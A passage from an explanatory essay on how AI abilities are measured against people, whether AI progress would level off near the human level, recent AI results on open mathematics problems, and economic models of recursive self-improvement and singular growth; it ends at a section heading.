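
Results from 15 language models suggest that different methods improve different abilities. Knowledge depends mostly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at social understanding. This fits the contingent view better than the deep one, although a company can use both methods on the same model.

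*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly with people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on the standard model of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a total of 100 would count as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
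|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This is a jagged profile, a mix of very strong and very weak abilities in one system. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from new experiences.

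The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't show how far a system exceeds that level. The speed score is low even though language models write much faster than people. GPT-5 earned all the available points for the speed of its reading, writing and arithmetic, but none on the seven other speed tests, which included reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. Most of those required it to process images or sound, which it did slowly.

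The total weights all ten domains equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one reasonable choice. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90 overall and still be badly handicapped by a lack of long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes an alternative to the simple average for a similar reason. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero.

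Developers often use a model's strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't remember last week's work can reread the full record, and a model that gets facts wrong can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these methods hide the weakness without removing it, and that rereading takes too much computation when a task lasts days or weeks.

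### Unfamiliar games

The best 2026 evidence on novel problems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, based its human comparison on about 500 members of the public whom it had not chosen for puzzle skill.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. They differ in the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves.

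| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over as the game goes on | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies' models because it is the same for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent as though the two models had been tested under the same conditions. With the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings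 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The comparison included only people who had finished the level, which makes the human median somewhat harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

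The gap between the harnesses suggests that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had worked out. When the adapter preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with the reasoning setting at "none". Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this workaround a contortion, but on the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Each game is fairly short, however, so the result is not evidence that a model can remember what it learned several days earlier.

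ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite solution, unlike most problems at work. Astra was also compared with typical people, not the best experts.

### Long office tasks

Work on an ordinary computer is a different kind of test because the steps are familiar but there are many of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 professional tasks that involve moving information between programs and documents to produce a finished product. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task.

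Even rare errors matter a lot in tasks of this length. If every step had to succeed, an agent that got each one right 99 per cent of the time would finish a 318-step task on about 4 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it would finish on about 73 per cent. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but the figures still show why a model that rarely makes an error on a short task may be unreliable on a long one. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the kinds of failure that OSWorld 2.0 examines include losing track of the requirements, mishandling intermediate information and failing to check the result.

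The scoring rule also affects how far behind AI appears to be. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes two rules for OSWorld 2.0, one that counts only tasks the agent finishes perfectly and one that gives credit for partial completion. An agent that did nine tenths of every task would score zero under the first rule and 90 per cent under the second. An employer might be happy with that agent if a person could easily do the missing tenth, but not if someone had to check all the work to find it.

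Another test, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), has tasks that average about nine interdependent subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on it, compared with 83.4 per cent on the original OSWorld, where most tasks have a single subgoal. It sometimes completed every subgoal but also spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions. These scores show that Opus 5 loses some reliability as tasks become longer and involve more programs. They don't prove that it is worse than an office worker, since people also make mistakes in such tasks.

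### Whether the low points are catching up

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the number of domains scored at zero fell from four to one. Scores for reasoning, vision and hearing all rose from zero in about two and a half years, so a low score at one date is poor evidence that AI systems can't gain an ability later.

But the ten scores became more spread out overall, with their standard deviation rising from 2.7 to 3.1 points. Mathematics rose by 6 points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't rise. If the total kept growing at the same average rate, it would reach 100 about three and a half years after GPT-5. But for the total to reach 100, any domain stuck at zero would have to start improving, and the average rate is no reason to expect that.

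ARC-AGI-3 is a better example of a weakness that shrank quickly. General ability may have improved, or developers may have worked on this kind of problem after a well-known test drew attention to it. Weaknesses that nobody has measured should also shrink if general ability improved, but if the gain came from targeted work, they may remain until somebody notices them and pays to fix them. Epoch AI doubts that there is a limit in principle to covering tasks one after another, but expects broad progress to continue only while developers can fund it.

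New tests can also make the jagged profile look more permanent than it is. Once models do well on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and the tests that the best models do badly on get the most attention. So there will always be a new list of things AI can't do, even if models soon learn to do each of them. Finding out whether people still have an advantage requires testing people and machines repeatedly on a fixed list of abilities.

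The evidence so far suggests that most of the weaknesses researchers can measure with short, clearly scored tasks are temporary. Long-term memory is the most doubtful case, because it had not improved at all by 2025 and the methods that compensate for this weakness have worked best on tasks that are finished within hours. The chance that AI surpasses people on every dimension can't exceed its chance on the weakest one, so progress on memory could matter more to that outcome than any further gain in mathematics.

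## Whether AI would level off at the human level

Long-term memory is only one weakness, but the plateau hypothesis is about AI ability in general. It has two versions. In the first, AI reaches about the level of the best people, and extra work then improves it hardly at all. In the second, AI can pass that level, but progress slows sharply there because each new gain takes far more work than the one before. A limit on AI ability that lies far above the human level doesn't support either version.

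The second version allows for more progress than it seems to. Suppose a field of science has 100 units of knowledge and human researchers add one unit a year. An AI learns all 100 units in its first year by reading their work, then does research ten times as fast as they do, adding 10 units a year. Its learning slows tenfold when it reaches the edge of human knowledge, but ten years later the field has about 200 units, compared with about 110 if people had worked alone.

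### Brains, machines and designers

Evolution shaped the human brain under limits that machines don't share. This weakens the simplest argument that AI would stop at the human level, which is that evolution has already made the brain about as good as a mind can be. A brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, and our ancestors had to find that energy in food. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Evolution also had little time, since most of the growth that separates our brains from those of other apes happened in the past three million years. *Human-level is not the limit* adds that evolution can't plan ahead. People are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, which is little reason to think the design is close to the best.

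A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, so there is probably room for AI to exceed human intelligence. But size and power alone don't produce intelligence. Elephants and sperm whales, for example, have much larger brains than people.

Another argument is that AI might level off near the human level because its designers are human. If Martians built AI, their progress might likewise slow as their machines approached the Martian level. However, designers don't need to be as good at a task as the machine they build for it. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, although its engineers would have lost badly to him. They only had to recognise which version of the program was better, which they could do by counting wins. The argument is stronger for tasks where designers can't tell whether a change is an improvement.

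Chalmers offers a general argument that AI would go past us. He calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved method produces more intelligent systems. His argument is roughly this:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will use an extendible method.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce an AI that is more intelligent than people.
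4. So, unless something intervenes, human-level AI will soon lead to AI beyond the human level.

The first premise isn't trivial. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses. Chalmers has similar doubts about copying a human brain in software. Once the copy is accurate, more accuracy wouldn't make it more intelligent, although a faster computer could still speed it up.

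The second premise could fail because of cost. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that spent $1 billion to reach the human level would need $1 trillion for the third gain beyond it. Progress would then level off gradually, without reaching a hard limit. The third premise could fail if the extension improved only some abilities. Larger models, for example, gain knowledge more readily than reasoning ability.

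Language models have improved steadily with more computing power, so their training looks like a method that can be extended. But it might still resemble copying a brain, because the models first learn to predict what people write.

### Learning from human text

A perfect imitator of people would be only as good as the people it imitated. If most writers make the same mistake about a subject, the best prediction of the next sentence includes the mistake. On this view, more computing power helps a model imitate human writers more accurately but never makes it think better than they do.

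Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disputed the idea that AI would level off at the human level in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it, including people's thoughts and the facts they were writing about. Someone could then ask the model what a person with far more insight than any real person would do, and the model might extrapolate to a good answer. Sutskever expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

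Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies 83 by 97 and writes "8,051 = 83 × 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first. To predict what follows, it has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. Similarly, a chemist can copy a melting point from an instrument, but a model can't predict the number reliably without knowing some chemistry. The writers' skill therefore doesn't limit what a perfect predictor would need to know. Real models are far from perfect predictors, so this argument shows only that models trained to imitate people could surpass human ability.

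An AI trained on human data can outperform the people who produced it. In a small 2024 experiment, reported in *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the moves in chess games between weak players, rated no higher than 1,000. When the researchers made a model favour its most likely moves, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most popular move avoids many of them. If each of 101 players has a 60 per cent chance of finding the best move, and their errors are independent, a majority will find it about 98 per cent of the time.

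However, voting can't produce a good move that hardly any of the players would choose. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them in this way. A model that learns from a crowd can outperform the crowd's typical member, but it is doubtful that it would produce ideas nobody in the crowd has had.

This leaves a strong argument for the slow version of the plateau. A bright 12-year-old can learn calculus, which took some of the best mathematicians in history to invent. AI has the same advantage while it is learning what people already know, but beyond that it has to make discoveries itself. A textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few hundred pages, whereas most raw measurements teach very little, and some take years to collect.

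In 2017, Chollet made the related argument that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in the language, mathematics and tools of a civilisation. A gifted child who grew up alone in a forest might become an expert on its plants but wouldn't discover quantum physics. In his view, a very capable AI would also depend on that shared culture, so it couldn't get far ahead of it alone.

AI already takes in more of this culture than any person can. Even if it could only copy people, a system that matched the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would have a wider range than any individual. It would fall short of Good's ultraintelligent machine but outperform nearly everyone. Millions of copies of such a system could also add to the culture. Chollet's point suggests that they would need one another's results, and sometimes laboratories, but not that they would stop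 at the human level.

### Learning without human examples

Developers can also train a system on something other than human behaviour, so the skill shown in human examples need not be an upper limit. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee.

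Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. Developers train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, as long as the program can check a solution. This method is extendible in Chalmers's sense, because developers can keep supplying harder problems. But training needs an occasional success, so, like repeated attempts alone, it can't help with problems the model has no chance of solving.

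Many tasks, such as writing a wise history of the French Revolution, have no such check. Developers can ask people to rate the model's answers, which can still take it past the raters' own ability, because people can recognize a better answer than they could write. Once the raters can no longer tell which of two answers is better, further training on their ratings rewards whatever sounds convincing to them. This is the most specific argument for a plateau near the human level, because it rests on a particular part of the training process that depends on human ability.

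### How long AI took to cross the human range

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes one argument for expecting that AI might pass through the human range of intelligence very quickly if it doesn't stop near there. The argument is that the brains of the most and least intelligent people are almost identical in design, which suggests that the range is narrow. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic can make a broken one fast in an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from building a rocket car.

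Less intelligent people may have the same good design as more intelligent people, but with more faults in it, such as harmful mutations. The difference in intelligence between two people would then be weak evidence of how hard it is to design a mind like either of them. A reader suggested that computers might also improve quickly through versions of one design with fewer faults. Grace replied that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, so it would be strange if developers had an excellent design and only broken copies of it.

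AI Impacts, the research project that published her essay, later collected data on several tasks. It estimated that chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players, and that Go programs took at least 30 years to do the same. Grace's argument is consistent with progress this slow.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and leading programs now have ratings above 3500. Programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, so the two scales don't match exactly. Taken at face value, a gap of 618 points means the program would score about 97 per cent on average against Carlsen at his best, counting a draw as half a win.

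Chess programs spent half a century within the human range and then went far beyond it, so a few years near the human level in any other field would be weak evidence of a plateau. The jump in mathematics from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows that progress can be much faster than it was in chess, though full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale require far less than a research mathematician can do.

### Open problems in mathematics

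Research mathematics is a good test of whether AI would level off at the human level. An open problem has no known solution for a model to copy from its training text, and a computer can check some proofs step by step.

People can still easily mistake an AI's copying for discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, had listed them as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

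By the following May, AI was making real discoveries. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more long-standing problems. However, if OpenAI publishes only its successes, outsiders can't tell how often its models fail.

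Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer test. Bloom chose the 68 problems he thought most significant and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

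Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts under looser conditions, many with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

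The solutions themselves were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and 172 attempts at the other problems produced nothing. Writing in Lean adds to the difficulty. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A low score on this test therefore partly reflects how much work it takes to translate mathematics into Lean.

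Astra's failures don't show that it is less capable than people, since nobody else had solved these problems either. It did solve some problems that mathematicians hadn't, though they might have done so with enough time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

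### What mathematicians have checked

OpenAI made that release on 6 October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased model and estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, across algebra, geometry, number theory and logic.

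OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of manuscripts answered one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. That would be an extraordinary record for one mathematician, but the model would still have failed on most of the problems.

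People and computers have checked only part of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Nobody has closely examined most of the unformalised proofs, so three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be right or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

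OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smoothly flowing fluid could develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The model's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and checking it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, says only that the problem has "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

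A Lean check proves that the formal argument is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match in this case. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

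It is also unclear how much the model achieved by itself. Two mathematicians who were close to a solution, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If the accusation is true, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can surpass people without human help.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a needle needs to turn, from three dimensions to any number. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* quotes OpenAI as saying that Lean has verified this refutation. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Its 1,147-page proof remains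 unpublished while five physicists examine it, so for now it is very weak evidence.

Even if we set aside every claim that only OpenAI vouches for, the five solutions that passed Epoch AI's checks are hard to reconcile with a hard stop at the human level. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a human had written it. An AI that could only repeat what mathematicians had written could not have solved them.

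### Proofs and explanations

Mathematicians have to explain proofs as well as find valid ones, and no program can check whether an explanation gives a reader any insight. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found it very hard to gain any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). One mathematician called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", though another found that those he read cited other people's work better than before.

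The contrast is useful because the subject is the same and much of the work came from the same company in the same few weeks. AI did best where a computer could check the result. Other fields broadly fit this pattern:

| Task | What settles whether the work is good | AI compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | The rules, at the end of each game | Far ahead |
| Proving theorems | A proof checker, if someone formalises the proof | Has solved problems that they had not |
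| Forecasting | The outcome, weeks or months later | About equal on ordinary questions |
| Explaining a proof | The judgement of readers | Often behind |

Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and there are other possible explanations. Developers have worked on games for far longer than on mathematical writing, and OpenAI may have cared more about getting proofs than about explaining them. It has promised better exposition. If later models explain their proofs as well as the best human authors, the case for a slowdown will be weaker, especially if they learn to do so by training on readers' ratings.

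An AI's ability to choose which questions to ask is even harder to check. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its problems itself, because those problems were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Even if it is true, it may take years to learn whether those problems lead to further progress.

The hard version of the plateau hypothesis, that AI abilities have a fixed limit near the human level, has already failed in games and probably in mathematics, and no argument for it explains why other abilities would have such a limit. The slow version, that progress slows near that level, remains plausible where training depends on human judgement or new knowledge comes from slow experiments. Any slowdown would probably come at a different point for each ability, and better ways of checking answers could shorten it.

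AI research involves both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, but nobody can check in advance whether a line of research deserves a year of effort. AI agents have so far been weaker at this kind of open-ended research.

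## How returns to self-improvement are modelled

Several recent models of AI self-improvement start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a theory of how new ideas drive economic growth. In the equation, growing research capacity speeds up progress, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it.

### The growth equation

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the equation to describe progress in software. One way to write it is:

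dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware yields |
| dA/dt | How fast software efficiency is rising |
| E | Research effort, such as the number of researchers at work |
| λ (lambda) | How strongly progress responds to extra effort. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work |
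| β (beta) | How quickly ideas get harder to find |
| θ (theta) | A constant that sets the overall pace |

The square-root assumption in the earlier comparison of fast thinkers and many thinkers corresponds to a λ of 0.5. The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it by about 29 per cent. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find.

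With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially for a long time. Toby Ord describes Jones's explanation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the extra people made up for the increasing difficulty of making further progress.

### Letting AI do the research

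Now suppose that AI can do everything the researchers do. Research effort is then the amount of hardware, C, multiplied by software efficiency. If a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, they can run 2,000 once efficiency doubles, without a single new chip. Replacing E with C × A gives:

dA/dt = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = θ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The model holds hardware fixed, so θ and C^λ are constants, and only the last term changes. Dividing by A again shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

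The ratio *r* = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, reduces the same test to one number. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. When λ is 1, *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Epoch AI borrows the names "foom" for an *r* above 1 and "fizzle" for an *r* below 1. Its estimates for various kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1, while Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software.

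Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. In the standard model, software efficiency affects the rate of improvement directly, because earlier progress makes further progress harder or easier, and indirectly, by enlarging the AI workforce. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1−β and the indirect effect has an elasticity of λ. Growth accelerates if the two add up to more than 1, which is the same condition as before. But Cunningham and colleagues don't assume constant elasticities,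 so in their framework acceleration can begin and later stop.

### Ten doublings

For example, suppose λ is 1 and software efficiency first doubles six months after AI takes over the research. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

| | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| *r* = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
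| *r* = 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 148 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of this table. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much research as the one before, so the tenth takes 181 times as much as the first. But the AI workforce is 512 times as large by then, so the tenth doubling takes only about a third as long as the first. When *r* is 0.8, the tenth doubling takes about 2,400 times as much research as the first, so the same 512-fold workforce needs nearly five times as long. Even as fish get harder to catch in Thorstad's pond, the wait between catches could shrink if each catch paid for more anglers.

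In the bottom row, where *r* is 0.8, efficiency also grows without limit. It grows roughly as the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run but still brings a thousandfold gain in a little over 12 years.

Early progress is again a poor guide, since the second doubling takes roughly five to seven months in all three cases. Fast progress isn't a reliable sign of a high *r* either. If the first doubling took one month, the ten doublings at an *r* of 0.8 would take about 25 months, less time than in the top row of the table, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that more productive research can make progress rapid without making it self-amplifying.

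The pace of acceleration depends on λ as well as *r*. When *r* is 1.2, ten doublings take 38 months if λ is 1 and 47 months if λ is 0.5, because a larger workforce wastes more of its effort when λ is lower.

### How many researchers a project can use

The equation treats λ as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from 10 billion to 20 billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that keeps adding engineers. No matter how many it adds, its productivity won't double within ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

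Better tools can raise the number of engineers the factory can use. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which co-ordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work. If *r* is above 1, the outcome then depends on how fast that technology improves:

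| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| Slower than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

With fixed hardware, an *r* above 1 is still necessary for an explosion in this model, but it is no longer sufficient. Hardly anyone has studied how the limit on parallel work changes. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work. AI researchers may work in parallel better than people do, since each new copy can begin with everything the others know, but he expects this to raise the limit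 rather than remove it.

Other simplifications make the standard model too pessimistic. For example, it lets AI researchers become more numerous but never better at thinking. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that was more effective. This holds only if the rest of the model is right. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as thinking, and the experiments still need as much computing power as before.

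### Growth towards infinity

In the top row of the table, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 6 months, the second 5.3, the third 4.8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 55 months in total, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point. This is singular growth, and mathematicians call the date when efficiency becomes infinite a singularity.

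Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite. The usual view is that something outside the model would intervene first. A model can still be useful up to that point, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish they will eventually fill. But it helps to know whether the approach to infinity comes from the feedback itself or from the particular equation.

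Part of it comes from the equation. In the standard model the rate of improvement is always proportional to a fixed power of A, and any power above 1 produces a singularity. Ord considers other rules:

| Rate of improvement proportional to | Growth of A over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Linear, adding the same amount each year | No |
| The square root of A | Proportional to the square of time | No |
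| A | Exponential, doubling at regular intervals | No |
| A × log A | Double exponential, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially | No |
| A² | Hyperbolic, going to infinity at a finite date | Yes |

Growth under the A × log A rule eventually overtakes every exponential but has no singularity. Ord suggests such a rule could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. He admits that the range of such rules is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. His more general reason to doubt singular growth is that each pass of the loop takes time.

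### Generation time

In the standard model, every tiny improvement immediately helps the search for the next one. In reality, a new training method may not help the AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it, so improvement can come in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also rises in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. At a distance of 30 metres, Ord calculates, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so people seldom notice the steps. In AI development, they can last months or years.

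He calls the time one pass takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear reactions. If each infected person infects two others, how fast the disease spreads depends on whether that takes three days or a month. Over 30 days, one case of the three-day disease leads to ten generations, with 1,024 new cases in the last, while one case of the other disease leads to two new cases.

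If every pass takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of passes fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This is true even if each pass squares the system's ability, or if passes get shorter but never drop below some minimum time, such as a day.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that escapes this limit. In his scenario, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. They double computing speed in two years and then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

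Ord states the general condition as a theorem. Ability goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The generation times, all added together, have a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, as in the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
2. Ability eventually passes every level if the loop runs enough times. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

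Solomonoff's loop meets both. Generation times of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet the Zeno condition because their total grows without limit. More than 12,000 of these generations fit into ten years, but there is no date by which infinitely many have happened.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. With those generation times, there is no singularity even if every pass multiplies the system's ability by an enormous and rapidly growing number. If the generation times shrink just fast enough for their total to be finite, there is a singularity even if the gains are 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Singular growth thus depends much more on how quickly the loop speeds up than on how much each pass achieves.

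Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. If every pass through a loop takes six months, and successive passes multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then to 1.5 and 0.75. It halves at every pass, as in Solomonoff's loop, but only two passes happen each year, so ability is still finite at any date.

### Growth with a minimum generation time

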